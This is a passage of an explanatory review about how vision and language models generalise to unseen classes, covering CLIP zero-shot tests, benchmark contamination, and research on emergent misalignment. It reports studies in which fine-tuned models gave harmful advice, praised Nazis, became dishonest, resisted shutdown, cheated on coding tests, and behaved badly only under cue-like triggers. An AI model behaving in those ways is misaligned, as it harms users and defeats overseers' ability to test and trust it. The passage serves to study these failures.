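Dividing each class's embedding by its length makes the embeddings comparable. CLIP then compares the photograph's embedding with each class's and picks the most similar class. If the similarities were 0.31 for "goblet", 0.27 for "vase" and 0.22 for "coffee mug", it would pick "goblet". A new class can be added by describing it in a few words, without further training.

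Unlike a list of attributes, the word "goblet" doesn't describe a stem or a bowl, so CLIP can use it only if its training connected that word, or closely related words, with pictures. An invented word would be of little use. CLIP's recognition of goblets by name is zero-shot in the sense that nobody supplied labelled goblets for the task, but its training data may well have included captioned ones.

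### A drinking-glass test with goblets held out

In *Semantic Segmentation of Transparent and Opaque Drinking Glasses*, Blänsdorf, Pöllabauer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the goblet example. They trained models on 5,000 computer-generated pictures of IKEA glassware to mark which pixels belonged to each of 15 kinds of glass. In one version they ignored all the goblet labels. They then tested the models on generated pictures and 225 real photographs.

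The researchers compared two models. Their own, TransCaGNet, is a generative method that represents each class by numbers learned for its name, mostly from text. They used German names as well as English ones because German has more specific words for beer and wine glasses. The other model, ZegCLIP, is built on CLIP.

The score for each class is the number of pixels the model correctly marked as that class, divided by the number that either the model or the answer key marked as that class. If the model marks 100 pixels as goblet, the real goblet covers 100, and the two areas share 50, the score is 50/150, or 33%. These are the goblet scores on the real photographs, after the researchers cleaned up the outlines with another program and merged some other kinds of glass that look alike.

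| Training | TransCaGNet | ZegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| With goblet labels | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Without goblet labels | 18.9% | 27.0% |
| Without goblet labels, with self-training | 35.5% | 41.6% |

Without the labels, both models still found goblets to some extent. TransCaGNet's score fell by nearly two-thirds, while ZegCLIP's fell much less, perhaps because CLIP had already learned what goblets look like. But ZegCLIP started with a lower score, so its smaller drop doesn't mean that it recognised goblets well.

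Self-training improved both scores, but it changes the test because the model now trains on pictures of goblets. It guesses labels for the unlabelled goblet pixels in the training pictures, then trains on those guesses. The training and test pictures also showed glasses from the same collection, which contained only two designs of goblet. Self-training raised ZegCLIP's score above what it achieved when trained with real goblet labels, which suggests that differences of this size may partly reflect chance or the details of training.

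On the generated pictures, TransCaGNet without self-training often labelled other glasses, especially water glasses, as goblets. When the researchers held out beer mugs, brandy snifters and carafes as well as goblets, self-training often led it to label all four as goblets. It apparently distinguished these glasses from the familiar ones but could not match each to its name.

### Shoes, hats and a garage sale

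A class can also be described by its purpose, as "drinking vessel" largely is. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduced OAK, a system for categories that people make up to suit a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale. According to the University of Michigan's news article about the work, *AI system discovers visual categories while adapting to new contexts*, a system shown only shoes would learn to find hats and luggage too. A language model could suggest hats because people who sell shoes might also sell hats, and the system could find luggage because many suitcases appear in the unlabelled pictures.

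It would be natural to conclude that the stated purpose allows the system to get from shoes to luggage. But the garage sale is an illustration, and in the experiments nobody told OAK the purpose. Wang and colleagues tested it on photographs of people, grouped by action, location or mood, and on computer-generated objects, grouped by properties such as colour. They never gave the system the words "action" or "mood". It had to work out the basis of the grouping from other information:

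- the names of half of the classes, with 16 labelled pictures of each
- a large set of unlabelled pictures, which included the new classes
- the number of new classes
- possible names for new classes, which ChatGPT suggested after seeing the known names
- everything CLIP had already learned

OAK leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds 50 trainable vectors, called context tokens, to the image encoder's input. Training adjusts these tokens so that similar pictures form clusters that match plausible class names. One set of tokens makes the encoder focus on people's hands and group pictures by action, while another makes it focus on the background and group them by location.

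The comparisons with simpler methods help to show where the improvement comes from.

| Accuracy on new classes | Action | Location | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with names suggested by ChatGPT | 38.6% | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| CLIP with the correct names | 80.3% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| Clustering CLIP's embeddings, with no further training | 53.9% | 71.1% | 78.2% |
| GCD, which retrains CLIP to form clusters | 67.8% | 80.8% | 40.6% |
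| OAK | 85.1% | 88.4% | 87.4% |

None of OAK's measured gain comes from a stated purpose. Guessed names alone did poorly, while simple clustering did much better on locations and moods, so the unlabelled pictures seem to have contributed a lot. The University of Michigan's article highlights the result on mood and compares it with CLIP and GCD, which scored far lower, but simple clustering came within ten percentage points of OAK.

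A high score also doesn't mean that OAK named the new classes correctly, because for the clustering methods, the researchers match each cluster to a true class after training and count how many pictures fall in the right cluster. OAK named the "cooking" cluster "preparing a meal", which is reasonable, but it named the "pouring liquid" cluster "carrying a box" and the "relaxed" cluster "admiring".

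For the vessel classifier, the equivalent would be labelled mugs and a set of unlabelled kitchen photographs, some showing goblets. OAK might well group the goblets together. The experiments don't show whether it would leave out a flower vase, because every test picture belonged to one of the classes.

### Sketches of things seen only in other styles

CLIP learned from so many web pictures that it is hard to tell which of its successes involve anything new. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, avoided this problem by training their own CLIP models on smaller datasets whose contents they controlled. They chose 15 test classes, including banana, lion and pizza, and tested whether a model could recognise sketches of these classes after seeing them only in other styles.

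Every training set included photographs of all 15 classes, so the experiment tested new combinations of a known class and a known or unknown style, not classes wholly absent from training. The equivalent for vessels would be to train a model on photographs of goblets and sketches of mugs, then test it on sketches of goblets.

The models had to choose among 345 class names for each sketch. The other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles. Kempf and colleagues kept the training sets similar in size, so that a model couldn't benefit just from seeing more pictures.

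| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and the four other styles | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the other 330 classes | 28.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of classes that were not test options | 36.9% |
| All styles, with sketches of the 330 classes and the test classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles helped considerably. A model that has seen lions as photographs, paintings and clip art is more likely to use features those pictures share, such as the outline of the mane. Most of the improvement came from related styles. When the researchers added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings substantially improved accuracy on sketches, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly reduced it.

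Adding sketches of 330 other classes didn't help, which is surprising because it gave the model thousands of examples of sketches. The score fell from 30.1% to 28.1%, but this drop is only a little larger than the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.8 points. With the largest dataset of natural images, the score rose slightly when sketches were added, from 51.2% to 51.7%. These results suggest that the sketches brought no clear benefit, rather than that they did harm.

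The rise to 36.9% suggests why. Every sketch in training showed one of the 330 sketched classes, so a model could learn to assume that any sketch shows one of those classes. Given a sketched lion, it would then favour "tiger" if it had seen sketches of tigers. When none of the classes sketched in training were test options, this assumption could no longer favour a wrong answer, and the model could benefit from what it had learned about sketches. Much the same bias made Direct Attribute Prediction fail, but here it applies to one style of picture.

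The replacement sketches came from a different collection and covered different classes, which could also explain the result. To test the shortcut more directly, Kempf and colleagues trained models on both sets of sketches and then gradually removed the original 330 classes. Accuracy on the test classes rose as they did so, with two exceptions. Ordinary classifiers, trained on labels instead of captions, showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 27.4% without sketches, 22.2% with sketches of the 330 classes, and 30.1% with the replacements. These results support the shortcut explanation fairly well, and the problem isn't limited to CLIP.

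The remedy is hard to apply in practice because somebody who trains a general-purpose model doesn't know which class names its users will type in, so they can't keep sketches of those classes out of training. Also, no training set without sketches of the test classes reached the 44.3% accuracy of the one that included them. When Kempf and colleagues added these sketches a few at a time, accuracy on the test classes rose roughly in proportion to the number added, and it reached the top score only when all of them were included.

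### Why doodles failed

Results were much worse when Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with doodles as the test style. A model trained on every other style, and on doodles of the other 330 classes, recognised 1.7% of doodles of the test classes. It recognised 50.7% of doodles of the classes it had seen doodled, so it had learned to recognise doodles but could rarely do so for classes it hadn't seen doodled.

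The researchers first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", which might have led the model to embed doodles separately from other pictures. They trained another model with neutral captions such as "a picture of a lion". Its final embeddings no longer separated doodles from the rest, but its accuracy on the test classes was still only 0.7%.

They then looked for differences in the steps leading to those embeddings. For each class in each style, they estimated how much every unit in the image encoder contributed to the score for the right class, and kept the top 10% in each layer. For each of these units, they found the three units in earlier layers that influenced it most. The resulting diagram, called a circuit, shows the units and connections that matter most for recognising, say, a doodled lion. Finally, they measured how similar each class's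 circuits were across styles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to the circuits for other styles. The corresponding average for the other styles was 0.268. Doodle circuits also shared fewer important units, and the gap was wider for the test classes. Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires enough shared circuitry. If the model recognises doodled cats with the same units as photographed cats, what it learned from photographs of lions can help it recognise a doodled lion. If it uses a largely separate circuit for doodles, that circuit has learned only the classes that appeared as doodles in training.

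This explanation fits the evidence, but the evidence is a correlation. Doodles look very different from other pictures, which could separately cause both the low accuracy and the different circuits. A stronger test would be to make a model share more of its circuitry and check whether its accuracy on new classes rises. The difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is small compared with the difference in accuracy, and we can't tell from one number how much sharing is enough.

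### Rare and new concepts in recent vision-language models

Many newer vision-language models join a separately trained image network to a language model, then train the two together on pictures with text. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tests whether such a model can link a picture to a word when both parts learned the concept separately but the joint training left it out. For example, the image network can distinguish zebras and the language model's training text mentioned them, but the paired data contains no zebras. The researchers used an image network trained on pictures alone, because CLIP's image network would already have learned from captions.

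The combined models failed to detect the missing concepts in every case, and one reported score was 3.8%. A language model's knowledge that zebras are striped and look like horses was evidently not enough for the combined model to recognise one. Goblets could likewise be familiar to both component models and still be a new class for the combined model.

A model may detect the right features but still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could infer what defines a new concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. It used synthetic pictures with new combinations of attributes, and photographs of newly described species. The title comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine's version of the Dalmatian puzzle, in which a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past.

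Ogata and colleagues tested reasoning separately from vision by giving the models the correct attributes of each picture. Several models still did badly, so poor vision can't fully explain their errors. Others did much worse when they used attributes predicted from the pictures, so their weak step was identifying the attributes. A better description of a goblet would help neither kind of model much.

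*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on more than 30,000 pictures covering 560 unusual concepts. Newer models did not necessarily recognise more of the concepts, and a model could improve overall without improving in every category. These results concern recognition of open-ended concepts in general. They can't show how well a model recognises a class it was never trained on, because the models' training data differed and the researchers did not control it.

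Invented objects give a cleaner test of novelty. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) used pictures of 90 visual concepts, many with a series of increasingly altered versions. The researchers taught five vision-language models names for the objects by example and compared their answers with 2,400 human judgements. The models had trouble learning concepts that contradicted what they had learned before. As an object changed, they became less likely to use its name, as people did, but they still applied it to versions that people rejected.

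## Do language models extend a narrow lesson as intended?

Language models often don't extend a narrow lesson as intended. Training a model on one kind of request can change how it answers unrelated requests. It can also have too little effect on requests the developers wanted the lesson to cover.

For a language model, a kind of task, topic or request can be treated as a class. Suppose a kitchenware shop fine-tunes a general-purpose chatbot, which means training the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples are customers' questions about coffee mugs, with short answers that always recommend the dishwasher. Questions about wine glasses and questions about tax are then unseen classes, though only in the fine-tuning data, since the chatbot's pretraining text probably covered both. The shop would like short answers about wine glasses too, but the dishwasher advice could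 ruin hand-blown crystal. It probably wants neither habit to affect answers about tax. The examples fit equally well whether each habit is meant for mugs alone, for wine glasses too, or for every topic, so this is another case of underspecification.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The usual test for it is a set of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"

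In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used matched controls to test whether any narrow fine-tuning would damage a model's good behaviour. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question got a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave each copy 44 prompts that might draw out malicious, illegal or unethical suggestions.

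The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers to the same questions did not. The topics were equally narrow for both groups, so the wrong answers caused the misalignment. When asked how to make money quickly, one copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

The effect can be strong. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent.

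### Harmful behaviour that the usual questions miss

Further fine-tuning can reduce the problem. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%.

Dubiński and colleagues show that a good score on the usual questions can be misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, and asked the eight questions with and without a cue from the training data. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to write its answer inside a Python template.

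| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, up to 90% insecure code in training | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| Coding cue, 20% insecure code in training | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding cue, 90% insecure code in training | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Training on harmless conversations afterwards had the same weakness. Even after 10,000 of them, a model could do well on the usual questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

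In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and were normal otherwise. They wrote each test question in two versions, one of which mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the training recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

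These rates are imprecise because they come from about 100 answers to each question, but they show that the lesson had spread well beyond recipes, to any conversation with even a slight connection to the sea. A developer who tested only fish recipes, which the training data already contained, or only unrelated topics would have missed this. Finding the lesson's actual scope requires questions that differ from the training examples to varying degrees.

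### Bird names, goblins and thousands of other cases

Harmless lessons can also spread beyond their subject. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described several cases of what they called weird generalisation. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) summarises one in which a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

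*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduces another case with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. After training only on matches between numbers and places, such as 91 and "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk, the model brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted. Both responses have some basis in the data. A writer who used only the old bird names might well have lived in the nineteenth century, but the training was meant to teach only the bird names.

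OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem in a commercial product, ChatGPT, which developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had rewarded a playful style for an optional "Nerdy" personality without realising that the reward favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

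Although OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Part of this spread may have happened because some of the model's answers became training data for later models. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This makes it hard to tell how much of the habit spread directly from the original lesson.

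Researchers knew of only dozens of cases of unintended generalisation until Ye and colleagues began producing them automatically. They chose eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown, and found 6,575 sets of about 150 ordinary-looking training examples that each induced one of them. One set contained everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

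The search used a small model, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. The effects were often modest, and some didn't recur when the researchers repeated the training. The number of datasets doesn't indicate how common such effects are in practice, because the researchers were searching for them.

Experts were poor at predicting the effects. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples of the data and tried to name a behaviour it induced. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A recent language model was right 86% of the time, but partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets in the test happened to induce.

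In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used training or prompts to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time, then measured how much the others changed. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some of the changes were unwelcome. Training models to be more cooperative, for example, also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

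### Why do models learn the broad lesson?

In the insecure-code experiment, "write insecure code" and "harm the user" fit the training data about equally well. Fine-tuning gives a model little reason to choose the narrower of two such rules. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, calculate the training error only on the model's answers, not on the users' prompts. Suppose a model starts out treating "give bad advice about everything" as 100 times as likely as "give bad advice only about cars". Both rules make bad answers to questions about cars equally probable, so after 6,000 such answers the odds are still 100 to 1. A person might find it suspicious that all 6,000 questions were about cars and narrow the lesson, but the training error doesn't take that coincidence into account.

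The model's inductive bias then determines whether training reaches the broad solution or the narrow one. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues measured this and found that training reaches the broad solution much more easily because it is more efficient and more stable. Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice while varying the size of the training steps in different ways. They found no run that fitted the advice at least as well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but they tested only one model on one dataset, and the runs may all have ended up at the same solution.

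Wang and colleagues suggest why the broad solution might be easy. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features. Strengthening any of ten features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them made the misaligned copies better behaved. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. On their account, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and a character who gives bad advice about cars tends to behave badly in other ways, so strengthening the whole character is an easy way to make the bad advice more probable.

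Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. They argue that the lesson simply spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activations for each of 822 test prompts and calculated

distance = 1 − cos(test prompt, average training prompt),

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models without fine-tuning.

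When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. If the model had simply become an evil character, its misalignment should not depend so much on the format.

Their correlations probably overstate how well distance predicts any single answer, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from whichever layer of the network worked best. A further argument against the persona account is also weaker than it looks. When Li and colleagues instructed four models to act evil, they found no consistent link between distance and harmfulness. The correlations averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model the instruction produced slightly more of the supposedly distinctive pattern than fine-tuning did.

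The two explanations are compatible. A prompt's distance from the training data could determine whether the lesson affects the model's answer, while the characters learned in pretraining could determine how. The fish experiment fits both, since prompts about the sea are closer to the training recipes and the model's answers to them were harmful in ways the recipes weren't.

### Predicting and limiting the spread

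Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how well a model learns a lesson and how far the lesson spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user on one topic, varied the training settings, and measured the behaviour on other topics. The rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic).

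Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of topics, nearly the same line fitted all five models. If α were −1 and β were 0.63, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice about 36% of the time.

Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, moved models along this line without changing it much, so they reduced the spread mainly by weakening the lesson itself. Updating only the last three layers did change the line for unsafe advice. For the spread from medical advice to home repairs, β was 0.37 when researchers updated only the last three layers and 0.63 when they updated only the first three. If α stayed at −1, the 36% in the example would become 26%. Flattery, however, spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers they updated.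 The line was also less reliable for a model that hadn't been used to fit it, especially for unsafe advice.

How far a habit spreads also depends on the system prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught two models four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. A habit tended to stay with its prompt if the prompt had put the model in an internal state far from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

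To test whether closeness causes the spread, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text the same way with a "playful" prompt as with no prompt. They then taught it to flatter users under the playful prompt. Flattery was 5.6 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others, compared with 26 points when they skipped the first step. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, and it suggests that a lesson taught under a prompt close to the default is likely to affect the whole model. The researchers also found that they could limit the spread by adding a training penalty for changes in the model's behaviour under a reference prompt. In one reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty reduced cheating on coding tests from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried.

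Predictions made without any training experiments are much weaker. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned other models on the same trait, the results correlated at 0.71 with the changes they were trying to predict. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, correlated at only about 0.35.

A model's training history and data can even reverse the result. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some saved copies from one pretraining run more misaligned and others slightly safer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls emergent misalignment brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Emergent misalignment is real, but a rate measured on one model and dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another.

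### When a lesson doesn't spread far enough

A classifier that screens prompts for malicious requests has to recognise kinds of attack absent from its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well such classifiers handle unfamiliar data, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Each classifier was a linear probe that used a language model's internal activations to label prompts as malicious or harmless.

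Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets together before dividing them into training and test portions, so the classifier is always tested on sources it has trained on. Fomin compared this with leaving one dataset out:

1. Train the classifier on every dataset except one.
2. Test it on the missing dataset.
3. Repeat until each dataset has been the missing one, then combine the results.

The table gives the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.

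| Source of the activations | Ordinary cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 99.8% | 82.9% |

A gap of 8 to 17 points can mean a large relative rise in errors. For Llama, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22. Some of this increase could come from combining the scores of separately trained classifiers, since those scores may not share a scale. Accuracy on single datasets avoids that problem and also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

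The likely cause is a shortcut. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often label a prompt by recognising its source. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing individual features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the results, so those features can't be the whole explanation. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data, didn't close the gap either.

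On new data, the classifiers applied the lesson too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others. The classifier that used Llama's activations missed more than half of the prompts in one unseen collection of harmful requests, and it wrongly flagged about 17% of an unseen collection of ordinary office emails.

Leaving out a dataset tests something different from leaving out a class. If five photographers each took pictures of mugs and wine glasses, leaving out one photographer would test the vessel classifier on new cameras and kitchens, but the classifier would still have trained on wine glasses. To test it on a new class, its makers would have to remove the wine glasses from all five collections. The equivalent for prompts is to leave out a whole category of attack, wherever it appears. Both tests are useful, and a developer who wants to know about new attacks from new sources needs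 to leave out a dataset and a category at once. Even then, the test will be too easy if the missing dataset was built in much the same way as the remaining ones.

### Success in unfamiliar environments

Most of these experiments gave a model a fixed set of examples to learn from. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark instead tests whether a model can work out what to do in an unfamiliar environment. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the benchmark's makers, describes a plan for hundreds of interactive environments that no model had seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model has to explore each environment, infer the goal and plan its actions. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people.

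Earlier versions of the benchmark used fixed puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even a carefully built set of these can become vulnerable to overfitting as more training data targets it. A high score may then reflect practice on similar puzzles more than an ability to handle new ones. Interactive environments are meant to make such practice less useful.

Learning an unfamiliar environment differs from extending a narrow lesson because the environment provides feedback. A player who wrongly assumes that a red square is a wall can find out by trying to walk through it. The vessel classifier gets no such correction when it rejects its first wine glass, and neither does the shop's chatbot when it recommends the dishwasher for crystal. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a model can find the right rule when it can test its guesses, but much weaker evidence about which rule it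 will adopt from examples that fit several rules.

Emergent misalignment isn't a lack of ability, because a model that suggests robbing a bank can usually give sensible advice about money, and did so before fine-tuning. Greater ability also doesn't reliably stop a model from extending a lesson beyond its intended scope. Ye and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's training in which a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it more dishonest, which the company discovered only after releasing the model.

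## Was the class really new to the model?

A test on a held-out class is weak evidence that a model generalises to new classes if the model was trained on that class at an earlier stage. The makers of the vessel classifier could remove every goblet photograph from their own dataset and still start from a network pretrained on thousands of goblet images.

A class can also be absent from all the training data and still be easy to classify. If the training set contains tumblers of many heights and widths, a model can classify an unseen highball glass by interpolating between similar tumblers in the set. A drinking horn that is also missing from the training set is much less like anything in it. Testing whether a class was new therefore involves checking both whether any training data contained examples of it and whether it lies outside the range those data cover. Good records can in principle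 show whether examples were present, but coverage is harder to establish because it depends on the measure of similarity.

### Test animals in the pretraining data

Zero-shot benchmarks once had this problem on a large scale. In one, researchers held ten of 50 kinds of animal out of training, but they extracted the image features using a network pretrained on ImageNet's thousand standard classes. Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten "unseen" animals were among those thousand classes: the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. In another benchmark, seven of the 12 unseen classes, including "mug", were also in ImageNet's thousand.

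The zero-shot methods were never given labelled pictures of pandas. But the network that measured the pictures had been trained on labelled pandas, so its measurements already separated pandas from other animals. The methods only had to connect that group to a description.

Xian and colleagues chose ten new test animals, none of them among the thousand classes. These are the results for five of the 13 methods they compared, when the only possible answers were unseen classes.

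| Method | Standard split | Corrected split |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.7% | 54.1% |
| ALE | 80.3% | 62.5% |
| GFZSL | 79.3% | 63.8% |
| SJE | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| Direct Attribute Prediction | 58.7% | 46.1% |

SAE went from first place to eighth, so the overlap had distorted the ranking of the methods as well as their scores.

The corrected split uses different animals, which may be harder to classify, and this could explain some of the drop. On the benchmark that included mugs, nine of the 13 methods scored higher after the correction. Better evidence that overlap raised scores comes from within the old splits, where every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others. On a bird benchmark with only one overlapping class out of 50, most scores changed little.

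BREEDS avoids the problem when researchers train the network from scratch, because they then know every class it has seen.

### Searching captions and pictures

When a model's training classes are listed, checking whether a test class is among them takes minutes. But nobody has a list of the classes in the hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures that a model like CLIP learns from. Searching the captions is unreliable, because a picture captioned "our anniversary" may show a goblet, and a caption may mention a goblet that the picture doesn't show. Many companies also keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it at all.

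Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched five public collections of captioned pictures for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and class names from 27 common tests. They indexed the nouns in every caption and used a program to tag the contents of the pictures. They measured a concept's frequency by counting the pairs in which it appeared in both the caption and the picture. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and picture had no concept in common.

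CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log<sub>10</sub>(frequency).

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore produced about the same gain. The table shows the average accuracy of two CLIP models with the same design, one trained on 12 million pairs and the other on LAION-400M, which has about 400 million.

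| Pairs found containing the concept | 12 million pairs | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

In the smaller collection, each additional ten points of accuracy on a concept required about ten times as many examples. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call zero-shot recognition reflects the presence of the test concepts in pretraining. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, and also in a collection of entirely generated pictures and captions.

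The top row matters most for a class that is supposed to be new, but it is the least reliable, because a search can prove that a class was present but gives only weak evidence that it was absent. The model trained on LAION-400M recognised about half of the pictures of concepts that the search never found, almost exactly the same share as for concepts with one to ten examples. It may have generalised to some of them from related concepts, but the search probably also missed examples. For names of several words, the caption search required every word to be present, so it would have missed a picture of a "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan" with the more likely caption "my old Volvo". Udandarao and colleagues say that their counts are noisy and tend to miss examples, and they left concepts with a count of zero out of their main results.

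They also collected pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, and tested 40 models on them. A large CLIP model from OpenAI scored 45.3% on these pictures and 75.5% on ImageNet. The best model scored 71.9% on the rare concepts and 83.4% on ImageNet, so stronger models had a smaller gap. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a tropical kingbird is hard to tell from its relatives however many pictures a model is trained on.

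Later work extended the counts to pairs of concepts. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ).

If "goblet" is in 1% of captions and "wine" is in 2%, we would expect both words in 0.02% of captions by chance. If both are actually in 0.2%, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 10. On generated pictures that each combined two concepts, CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, and the accuracy gap was 18%. A goblet beside a bottle of wine is therefore an easier test than a goblet on a skateboard, even if CLIP has seen many goblets and skateboards.

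CLIP can also handle new combinations of objects, though. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested it on objects that never appeared together in the pretraining data, and found that the frequency of the individual objects in that data still predicted how well CLIP did.

### Training from scratch on filtered data

A more reliable check is to remove the class from the training data and train a new model, but this takes a lot of compute and the removal has to be thorough. Two studies of CLIP reached different conclusions because they removed different things. Both were about styles of picture, such as sketches, but the same problem arises with classes.

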